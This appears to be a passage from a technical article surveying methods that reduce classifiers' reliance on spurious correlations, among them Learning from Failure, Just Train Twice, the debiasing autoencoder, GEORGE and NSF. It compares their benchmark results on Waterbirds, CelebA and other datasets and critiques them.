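Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, rely on an assumption about learning speed instead of a named feature. They trained networks on a Colored MNIST in which 99% of the digits had the typical colour of their class. A network trained to predict the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to predict the colour from the same biased images scored 99.97%. The correlation was the same in both tasks, but it reduced accuracy only when the unwanted attribute was easier to learn than the target.

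When colour was the shortcut, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. So early in training, an example with a high loss is probably bias-conflicting.

The algorithm trains a biased network and a debiased one at the same time, on the same batches. The biased network uses the generalised cross-entropy loss

(1 − p^q) / q

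where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, and one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The network therefore keeps improving on whatever it already gets right and largely ignores the rest.

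The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example's loss multiplied by its *relative difficulty*

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks on that example. Suppose a digit has its usual colour, the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and the debiased network gives it 0.8. The weight is 0.04. If the digit has an unusual colour and the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.4, the weight is 0.77.

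Nam and colleagues compared this method with others on Colored MNIST. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, on test images whose colour is unrelated to the digit.

| Bias-conflicting share of training data | ERM | REPAIR | Group DRO | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| 2% | 62.3 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 80.5 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
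| 0.5% | 35.3 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 63.4 |

Learning from Failure did better in this comparison than REPAIR and group DRO, although only those two had access to the colours. On CelebA hair colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

The method depends on its unusual loss function. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy in the 1% setting was 49.9%, no better than ERM. A network trained this way learns some of the digit shapes as well as the colours, so its errors are a less reliable guide to which examples conflict with the bias.

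### Just Train Twice: repeating the errors

*Just Train Twice* gets by with ordinary training in both stages:

1. Train a model by ERM for a small number of epochs, T, and collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the *error set*.
2. Train a new model on data in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.

The first stage has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training example, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds the best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100. Among values of T between 20 and 100, only those from about 40 to 60 gave high worst-group accuracy.

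The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only group DRO used attribute labels on the training data, but the experimenters tuned every method on a validation set that also had these labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
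| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

By these figures, Just Train Twice closes three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. In the benchmark by Idrissi and colleagues, however, it was only 0.6 points ahead of ERM over the four datasets, and behind it on CelebA. Much of the gain in the table above therefore seems to come from a weak baseline, especially on CelebA.

### What is in the error set?

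The experimenters had the attribute labels, so they could check which examples the first stage had selected. The table covers the group on which ERM did worst.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Share of error set | Proportion caught | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 100 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 50 |
| MultiNLI | Neither, with negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 6 |
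| CivilComments | Toxic, mentions Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 6 |

The error sets include most of the worst group, but they also contain many bias-aligned examples. Judging from the proportions reported for each group, waterbirds on water make up about half of the Waterbirds error set. Blond women make up about three quarters of the CelebA error set. *Just Train Twice* suggests that class imbalance causes these errors, since waterbirds and blond people are the rarer classes in their datasets.

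CivilComments is the extreme case. Its error set holds about 11% of the training data, the same as the share of toxic comments. Toxic comments are over-represented in the error set by a factor of about 8.5, whichever identity they mention. Both figures are consistent with a first model that classified nearly every comment as non-toxic. Repeating its errors would then amount to giving the toxic class more weight, which would explain why RWY, which only balances the classes, did almost exactly as well on CivilComments in the benchmark by Idrissi and colleagues.

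An impure error set can still greatly weaken the correlation between attribute and label. On Waterbirds, the reported proportions and λ = 100 imply a training set in which waterbirds make up roughly 56% of the images with a land background and 67% of those with a water background, compared with 1.6% and 85% in the original data. The groups are still far from equal in size, and waterbirds on water become the largest, but the background now predicts the bird poorly.

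This may be why the bias-aligned errors matter. Removing all waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. By the same arithmetic, with λ unchanged, most birds on water would then be landbirds, so a water background would indicate a landbird. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The method works by changing the group proportions, and it makes little difference which images from each group it repeats.

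The error set also can't be recomputed too often. Recomputing it every 10 epochs from the errors of the model being trained reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, while recomputing it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. As the new model learns, its errors are no longer those of a model that relies on the background.

### AFLite: dropping the easy examples from text datasets

Writers of text datasets often leave accidental clues to the label, like the negation words in MultiNLI. *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a dataset of commonsense language puzzles, introduced a filter called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) to remove examples with such clues. AFLite begins with *embeddings*, fixed vectors that a pretrained language model computes from each example. For *WinoGrande*, the dataset builders fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 examples, used it to compute embeddings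 for the other 47,000, and discarded the 6,000.

The filter then works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on a random subset of the examples, and use it to predict the labels of the rest.
2. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. Score each example by the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made for it.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on the order of events in a text, used 20 logistic regressions and scored each example by the share of its predictions that were correct. It removed every example that scored above 0.8. For instance, if 10 of the classifiers made a prediction for an example and 9 were correct, the example would score 0.9 and be removed.

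AFLite resembles REPAIR, since both fit linear classifiers to fixed features and penalise the examples those classifiers get right. REPAIR's features represent a specific suspected bias, whereas AFLite uses general-purpose embeddings. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents this as an advantage, because the filter can remove examples with biases that nobody had noticed. However, a good embedding also encodes the meaning of the text, so a linear classifier may get an example right for a legitimate reason, and AFLite still removes it.

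### Sampling by the probability of disagreement

Most of these weights come from rules of thumb. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derive theirs from an objective. They treat the data as only two groups, bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, and minimise the larger of the two average losses. They then assume that the loss is always larger on the bias-conflicting group. Under that assumption, the objective is simply the average loss on bias-conflicting examples, which is the same as a weighted average over all n examples:

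(1/n) Σ [p(conflicting | xᵢ) / p(conflicting)] · ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Without attribute labels nobody knows p(conflicting | x). Han and colleagues substitute the probability that a biased model disagrees with the label, and they train that model with the same generalised cross-entropy as in Learning from Failure.

Taken literally, the formula gives bias-aligned examples no weight. On Waterbirds that would leave only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the background would predict the bird perfectly, in reverse. The substitute avoids this if the biased model's probabilities are realistic. In the earlier example, the two classes are balanced and the attribute matches the label 95% of the time. A biased model that uses only the attribute should disagree with the label with probability 0.05 on bias-aligned examples and 0.95 on the others. Sampling in proportion to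 these probabilities makes the attribute uninformative, because each kind's share of the data times its weight is the same (0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95), so each makes up half of the draws.

If the model is overconfident and the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, bias-conflicting examples make up 84% of the draws, so the attribute usually points to the wrong label. Generalised cross-entropy encourages confident predictions, so training with it risks this overcorrection.

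Han and colleagues report the best results on six benchmarks among methods that do not use attribute labels. On a biased set of face photographs where 0.5% of the training examples were bias-conflicting, they report accuracy on bias-conflicting test images 20.87% higher than with ERM and 6.2% higher than with the best competing method.

### When the bias is not the easier feature

Every method above that uses a biased model assumes that the model learns the bias first. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (*Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, 2023) tested Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST over a wider range of bias than Nam and colleagues had. They also proposed a simpler weight, (1 − p)^q, where p is the biased model's probability for the correct label. This weight equals the disagreement probability when q = 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unbiased test images.

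| Bias-conflicting share of training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | Weight (1 − p)^q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9 | 70.2 | 85.2 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| 5% | 85.5 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| 2% | 73.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| 1% | 59.4 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| 0.5% | 43.7 | 60.4 | 71.6 |

With 20% bias-conflicting examples, Learning from Failure scored 25 points lower than doing nothing. Vandenhirtz and colleagues conclude that colour was probably not the easier feature in those training sets. If so, the biased network had learned at least partly from shape, and the examples it got wrong were badly written digits, which dominated the training of the second network.

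Without attribute labels, a practitioner doesn't know whether bias-conflicting examples make up 1% or 20% of the data. A validation set with attribute labels would reveal any loss of accuracy caused by reweighting. Without one, that loss could be mistaken for the drop in accuracy that debiasing usually causes.

### Rare or mislabelled?

A model that relies on the background misclassifies a waterbird on land. Its prediction also disagrees with the label on a landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird". Both images have a high loss, so methods that look for failures give both a high weight. Just Train Twice with λ = 100 would repeat the mislabelled image a hundred times.

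Because bias-conflicting examples are rare, mislabelled examples can outnumber them even when the error rate is low. Suppose that 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong at random. About 350 landbirds on land are then labelled "waterbird", along with about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land, so seven in eight images in this apparent group are mislabelled. Recording the backgrounds doesn't help, because the errors are in the bird labels. Balancing the four apparent groups would give this mostly mislabelled group a quarter of the total weight.

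Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at random to measure the effect of label noise. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, Group DRO, which had full attribute labels, fell from 90.6% to 72.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples and retrains only the last layer, fell from 88.3% to 58.7%.

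Their alternative does not use the loss to choose weights. It compares each training example with a small reference set:

1. Take validation images with correct labels and known attributes, and build a reference set mostly or entirely from the bias-conflicting groups.
2. Within each class, compute the cheapest way to move the weight of the training examples onto the reference examples. This is an *optimal transport* problem. The cost of moving a unit of weight is the squared distance between the two images' feature vectors, which come from a pretrained network.
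3. The solution assigns each training example a number f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
4. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ is a tuned constant, and train once by ERM on the weighted data.

A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird is compared with the reference waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues found that its features lie far from those of the reference birds, so it gets a low weight. Typical waterbirds on water get low weights for the same reason. On clean data, the average weights were 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 1.9 for waterbirds on water. Both landbird weights are close to those needed for equal groups. Waterbirds on land get about half of the 21.4 that equal groups would require, and waterbirds on water get about two thirds more than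 the required 1.13.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent. KNN-RAD is an earlier method that uses each example's nearest neighbours to correct suspicious labels.

| Training labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 58.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 87.9 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 52.9 | 68.9 | 85.3 |

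On CelebA, optimal transport fell from 90.4% to 78.2% over the same range, and KNN-RAD fell from 83.9% to 70.2%. The gap between the two methods was larger when the noise affected only the rare groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, KNN-RAD reached 7.5% on Waterbirds, while optimal transport reached 78.3%. Most of a rare image's neighbours then have wrong labels too, so correcting its label from theirs makes the errors worse.

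These are large differences, but the method uses more information. Its reference images have correct labels and known attributes, and it uses them to set the training weights directly, whereas Just Train Twice uses such images only to choose its settings. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a group with no validation images remains an open problem. The method also depends on the pretrained features. If these mainly encoded the background, a mislabelled landbird on land would lie close to the real waterbirds on land and receive a high weight.

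### Blurring the images after training

Early stopping is the weak point of Just Train Twice because choosing when to stop usually requires validation images with attribute labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a test that works on a fully trained network, after the loss has become small on every example. The test assumes that such a network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule and has memorised the others one by one, so a perturbation should change the memorised predictions more easily.

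The test blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. The flagged and unflagged images in each class form two groups, and a new network trains on equal numbers of draws from each group. On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two bias-conflicting groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting, because the bias-aligned groups are much larger. Retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when training used the true groups.

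The result comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur or compare the method with others. The ERM baseline is also weak. Idrissi and colleagues tuned plain ERM to 85.5% on the same dataset, as high as Kumar's network reached with the true groups, although they used attribute labels to choose the settings.

Blurring removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes and colours, so the method relies on the shortcut being coarser than the real evidence. That suits a dataset where the shortcut is the scenery and the real evidence is a bird. If the shortcut were a fine texture, blurring might change the predictions for bias-aligned images instead. Label noise is another untested case. A network can fit a mislabelled image only by memorising it, so blurring would probably flag many of those images too.

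## How does resampling by rarity in a latent space work?

Resampling by rarity treats an image as rare if few others lie near it in a latent space, and draws it more often. Nobody has to label an attribute or even suspect that it is biased, whereas REPAIR needs someone to choose the fixed features it works on.

### The debiasing autoencoder

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2019) built the debiasing autoencoder to train a face detector, which decides whether an image contains a face. They were concerned that a detector would miss the kinds of faces that were rare in its training data.

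Their method extends the *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress inputs and restore them. The first network, the *encoder*, turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of k latent variables. A random draw then sets the value of each variable:

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The second network, the *decoder*, tries to rebuild the image from these values. The published code uses 100 latent variables for a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, which contains 12,288 numbers, so only the main features of the image can get through. Because of the random draw, the decoder also has to produce similar images from nearby latent values.

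The debiasing version gives the encoder one more output, the probability that the image shows a face. One network therefore classifies images and compresses them. Its loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- **Classification loss:** the ordinary cross-entropy between the predicted label and the true one.
- **Reconstruction loss:** the distance between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
- **Latent loss:** ½ Σ (σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the latent variables. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and it keeps the latent values in a common range.

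Images without a face contribute only to the classification loss, since the aim is to balance the faces.

The resampling works as follows in each epoch:

1. Encode the training faces to get their current latent values.
2. For each latent variable, make a histogram of these values. Let Qᵢ(x) be the share of faces that fall in the same bin as face x on variable i.
3. Give each face a weight proportional to the product, over all latent variables, of 1 / (Qᵢ(x) + α).
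4. Draw the faces for the epoch's batches with probabilities proportional to these weights.

The constant α controls the strength of the resampling. Suppose the only latent variable has two bins, which hold 95% and 5% of the faces. With α = 0.1, a face in the common bin has a weight of 1/1.05 and a face in the rare bin has a weight of 1/0.15, which is seven times as large.

| α | Weight of a rare face relative to a common one | Rare bin's share of draws |
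|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 18.6 | 50% |

As α approaches zero, the ratio approaches 19, the same as balancing the two bins by hand. The effect of α also depends on how fine the histogram is. If two bins hold 5% and 0.5% of the faces, α = 0.1 makes a face in the rarer bin only 1.4 times as likely to be drawn as a face in the other.

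### The face-detection test

Amini and colleagues used 400,000 images, half of them celebrity faces from CelebA and half pictures of other things, and held back a fifth for validation. They tested the detectors on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, balanced by gender and skin tone. The detector examined windows of different sizes in each photograph, and a positive result in any window counted as a detection. They measured bias as the variance in accuracy across four groups (lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women). They trained every model five times.

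| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Variance across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.13 | 28.84 |
| Autoencoder, α = 0.1 | 95.84 | 25.43 |
| Autoencoder, α = 0.05 | 96.47 | 18.08 |
| Autoencoder, α = 0.01 | 97.13 | 9.49 |
| Autoencoder, α = 0.001 | 97.36 | 9.43 |

The standard deviation in accuracy between groups fell from 5.4 points to 3.1. Accuracy on lighter-skinned men was the highest throughout and hardly changed. Accuracy on darker-skinned men rose significantly but remained lower. Amini and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small number of darker-skinned men in the training data, since resampling can only repeat existing pictures.

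The ordinary classifier had no latent variables or decoder, so the first row differs from the others in architecture as well as resampling. Learning to rebuild faces might improve a detector even without resampling. Comparing values of α isolates the effect of resampling better because the network stays the same, and the change across those values accounts for about four fifths of the fall in variance and two thirds of the rise in mean accuracy. An autoencoder trained without resampling would have separated the two effects completely, but the table doesn't include one.

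The benchmark also doesn't measure false positives. Every photograph in it shows a face, so a detector that mislabels other images as faces could still score well. The validation set includes images without faces, but its faces come from the same skewed collection as the training faces.

To see what the method treated as rare, Amini and colleagues compared the ten training faces with the lowest sampling probabilities to the ten with the highest. The lowest-probability faces had similar skin tone and hair colour and a forward gaze. The highest-probability faces included darker skin, hats, glasses, shadows and tilted heads. Changing one latent variable at a time and decoding the result altered features such as skin tone, hair, age and the direction of the head. So the method picks up skin tone, but it also more often samples pictures that are unusual in other ways.

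### What separate histograms miss

A single histogram over all latent variables would have too many bins to fill. With 100 variables and ten bins per variable, it would have 10¹⁰⁰ bins. The debiasing autoencoder instead uses one histogram per variable, which is accurate only if the variables are independent.

Suppose that two latent variables each take the values "low" and "high", with these joint frequencies:

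| | Second variable low | Second variable high |
|---|---|---|
| First variable low | 45% | 5% |
| First variable high | 5% | 45% |

Each variable is low half the time and high half the time, so every example gets the same weight, 1/(0.5 + α)², and the resampling has no effect. Weights based on the joint frequencies would make examples in the two rare cells nine times as likely to be drawn as the rest. The data have the pattern of a spurious correlation. If the first variable were the kind of bird and the second the background, the rare cells would be the bias-conflicting groups.

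Separate histograms can also correct too much. Suppose that two latent variables both encode skin tone, and that 5% of faces fall in the rare bin on both. The weight then includes the same rarity twice. At α = 0.01, these faces make up 93% of the draws, instead of the 46% they would make up if only one variable encoded skin tone, so the imbalance reverses. The latent loss partly reduces both problems by pushing the latent variables towards independent normal distributions, but it competes with the other two losses and doesn't guarantee independence.

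Even perfect histograms would not necessarily remove a link between label and attribute. This issue hardly arises in face detection, because an image with no face has no skin tone. The problem there is that some faces are rare within their class. In Waterbirds, images of both classes have backgrounds. If resampling put half of the waterbirds on each background and left the landbirds alone, waterbirds would make up 75% of the images with water (down from 85%) and 14% of those with land (up from 1.6%). The background would still be a strong clue to the label.

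Making the two backgrounds equally common over the whole dataset would help even less, because every land image would get the same weight whichever bird it showed, and waterbirds would remain 1.6% of the land images. The link between bird and background disappears only if each class has the same mix of backgrounds, for instance because the resampling flattens the distribution within each class separately.

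### Replications and comparisons

Independent evidence on the debiasing autoencoder is limited and mixed. In *De-biasing a Facial Detection System Using VAE*, Kandge, Kandge and colleagues (2022) trained it on two image sets, of about 110,000 and 300,000 images, and tested it on the same benchmark of parliamentarians. It beat their ordinary classifier in all four groups with both training sets, but its overall accuracy was only about 71% with the smaller set and 79% with the larger, compared with 97% in the original experiment. The improvement is in the same direction as the original, but such weak models provide little evidence about whether the original gains would recur in a good detector.

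*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks, 2023) applied the method to 32,900 greyscale photographs of faces, covering eight expressions. "Happiness" makes up 27.5% of the images and "contempt" 0.4%. Over ten runs with different splits of the data, ordinary accuracy fell from 47.8% to 46.7%, while balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 35.6% to 38.0%.

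| Expression | Images | Ordinary classifier (%) | Debiasing autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 5,072 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Fear | 3,454 | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| Disgust | 795 | 21.5 | 34.1 |
| Contempt | 130 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

The gain on disgust is substantial, but the gain on contempt amounts to about one more correct image per run, because each validation set held only 13 contempt images. The rare groups here were the classes themselves, which are already labeled in any classifier's training data. Drawing equally from each class would have targeted them directly. Amigo Galán and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

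*Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores* (Derman, 2021) reports the least favourable result. Derman used 47,009 images to train for classifying faces as male or female, and built a new test set of 2,736 celebrity photographs in four groups. The table gives percentage accuracy on the whole photographs and on the same photographs cropped to the face.

| Group | Ordinary, whole | Autoencoder, whole | Ordinary, cropped | Autoencoder, cropped |
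|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 75.6 | 70.1 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 35.1 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 87.6 | 89.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Darker-skinned women | 60.9 | 31.1 | 47.1 | 25.8 |

Derman reports an overall accuracy on whole photographs of 63.9% for the ordinary classifier and 49.2% for the autoencoder. The second number must be wrong, because the group sizes and group accuracies imply 58.9%. For cropped photographs, the autoencoder's reported 48.7% should be 66.5%, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary classifier. Even with these corrections, the autoencoder is worse overall, and its accuracy on darker-skinned women is about half that of the ordinary classifier.

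Derman's adaptation of the method may be partly to blame. It applied the reconstruction and latent losses only to images of women, following a rule from face detection, where the other class contains no faces. In gender classification, the same rule leaves out half the people. Derman also concluded that lighting, head position, facial expression and sunglasses or hair covering the face mattered more in this dataset than skin colour.

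For comparison, Derman also tested adding altered copies of training images whose predicted scores were far from their labels, a method closer to Just Train Twice. On cropped photographs, its accuracy was 75.5% overall and 83.7% on darker-skinned women, but accuracy on lighter-skinned men fell from 99.0% to 63.3%. This method also used a different final classifier, so the copies may not explain the whole difference.

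### GEORGE: clusters as groups

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) looks for whole groups instead of scoring single examples. It starts from the observation that the final layer of a classifier receives only the features, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A group with much lower accuracy must therefore lie at least partly in a different region of the latent space, where a clustering algorithm might find it.

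Their method, GEORGE, has these steps:

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Take the features from its second-to-last layer and reduce them to a few dimensions.
3. Split each class into clusters. Standard algorithms often missed small clusters, so GEORGE first makes too many and then discards the spurious ones. It chooses the number of clusters automatically.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, treating each cluster as a group.

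The weights in the last step therefore depend on each cluster's loss, not its rarity. Clustering within each class also avoids flattening only one class, because group DRO uses clusters from every class.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% with ERM to 76.2%. On CelebA it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true groups. Impure clusters may explain the gap. In every CelebA run, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but the lower bound on their share of that cluster was only 14%. For waterbirds on land, the corresponding lower bounds are 91% and 19%. A cluster that just met both would contain 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 217 waterbirds on water.

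On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues got much better results by replacing the ERM features with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. Blond men then made up at least 93% of the best-matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But on the other datasets, BiT features gave worse results than the ERM features. The method offers no way to tell beforehand which features to use.

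GEORGE's results also depended on when training stopped. It stops at the point where accuracy on the worst validation cluster is highest, so it needs no attribute labels. Sohoni and colleagues normally weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the skewed training data. Without those weights, half of each class in the validation set appears on each background, and worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%.

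Clustering can reveal a model's weaknesses even when retraining doesn't fix them. In a skin-lesion dataset, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch, and GEORGE separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The ERM model's overall AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) was 0.957, but it fell to 0.875 when the only benign images included were of lesions that had required a biopsy. Group DRO on the clusters did not improve the lower AUROC, but a clinic that knew only the overall AUROC would overestimate the model's performance on these difficult cases.

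*Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares GEORGE with methods that use attribute information. The paper's method, Concept DRO, trains a linear classifier to recognise the attribute from a small set of example images, uses the classifier to estimate the groups, and applies group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

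| Method | Attribute information | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| GEORGE | None | 76.4 | 76.2 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation labels | 74.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Concept DRO | Example images | 69.3 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation labels | 74.7 | 89.9 | 88.9 |

GEORGE matches group DRO on coloured digits, where colour and shape form clear clusters, but falls far behind it on faces. Concept DRO does much better than GEORGE on both photographic datasets, using 100 generated images of the attribute, such as bamboo and lakes. However, someone has to name the attribute, and the images have to resemble the data. When the images came from the prompts least tailored to Waterbirds, Concept DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 53.1%, below ERM's.

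A cluster can reflect any regularity in the images, and most regularities are harmless. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use an impossibility result for a related problem to argue that finding the biased subgroups requires additional information. Their method uses the classifier's losses, scores and errors to choose directions in a latent space. GEORGE already uses some information of this kind, since its features come from a classifier trained on the labels.

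### NSF: distance from the class average

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), a method that replaces clustering with a simpler test. NSF averages the features of each class and flags every example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. Li and colleagues justify the test with a model in which each example has a spurious feature of size B and a true feature of size 1.

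Suppose B is 2, the two kinds of bird are equally common, and 95% of each stand on the matching background. A waterbird on water has the features (2, 1), where the first number is the background and the second is the bird. A waterbird on land has the features (−2, 1). The average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird is at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at a squared distance of 14.4 from the average waterbird but only 4.0 from the average landbird, so the test flags it. When the two waterbird groups are counted equally, their average is (0, 1), because the background cancels out.

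NSF uses this result in three further steps:

1. Within each class, average the flagged and unflagged examples separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages as the target for that class.
2. Learn one scaling and shift for each feature that moves all examples towards their class's target. In the example, this would shrink the background feature to zero and keep the bird feature.
3. Train a new final classifier on the altered features, drawing equally from flagged and unflagged examples. Leave out flagged examples that still lie closer to the wrong class after the shift.

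Li and colleagues tested NSF on four datasets with ten random seeds each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation for NSF.

| Dataset | ERM | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 91.1 ± 0.6 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 79.5 ± 0.2 | 69.9 |
| Mean | 61.2 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

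NSF matches group DRO's mean without attribute labels, but only because of CivilComments. On the other three datasets, it averages 82.8%, compared with 86.0% for group DRO. Removing a spurious feature does not easily explain the CivilComments result, since identity mentions are only a weak clue to toxicity. The group DRO scores are also identical to those in *Just Train Twice*, which suggests that Li and colleagues did not rerun group DRO, and the NSF and group DRO experiments may have defined the CivilComments groups differently. The ERM baselines for the two image datasets are weak, scoring far below the tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues.

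In an ablation on Waterbirds, shifting the features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, rebalancing the flagged examples alone raised it to 86.9%, and doing both raised it to 91.4%. Either of these two main components alone therefore gives most of the benefit.

Li and colleagues learned the shift from validation images, which in Waterbirds are balanced between backgrounds within each class. This balance might have made the task easier, but it can't fully explain the method's performance, because worst-group accuracy was only 74.0% when they replaced the flagged and unflagged groups with random ones.

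They also tested NSF on CheXpert, a dataset of over 200,000 chest X-rays for which they named no spurious attribute in advance. Compared with ERM, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. Worst-group accuracy was 60.4% for Just Train Twice and 74.5% for group DRO. Once the features are available, NSF takes 2 to 16 seconds on the four main datasets, whereas GEORGE has to train a second network.

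The distance test works only when the spurious feature is strong enough. In the model of Li and colleagues, (2ρ − 1) · B² must be greater than 1, where ρ is the share of examples whose spurious feature matches the label and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the true one. When ρ is 95%, B must exceed 1.05; when ρ is 55%, it must exceed 3.2. Below that threshold, the bias-conflicting examples stay closer to their own class's average, so the test doesn't flag them. Li and colleagues acknowledge weak biases as a limitation.

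## Can missing combinations be made by altering latent codes?

Balancing Waterbirds by repetition shows a network the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how this lack of variety affects accuracy. They used Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, whose small photographs show ten classes of object, each usually with its own kind of damage, such as frost or blur. They drew the bias-conflicting images from a small pool or one five times as large, and varied how many went into each batch of 256. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unbiased test images.

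| Pool of bias-conflicting images | Number per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data (under 500) | 2 | 49.9 | 24.0 |
| 1% of the data (under 500) | 128 | 67.2 | 33.1 |
| 5% of the data (over 2,200) | 2 | 78.0 | 36.7 |
| 5% of the data (over 2,200) | 128 | 83.8 | 47.0 |

On both datasets, two images per batch from the large pool worked better than 128 per batch from the small one. New bias-conflicting images would therefore help more than extra copies of existing ones. If a combination never occurs in the data, making new examples is the only way to get it into training.

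### SMOTE: new points between neighbours

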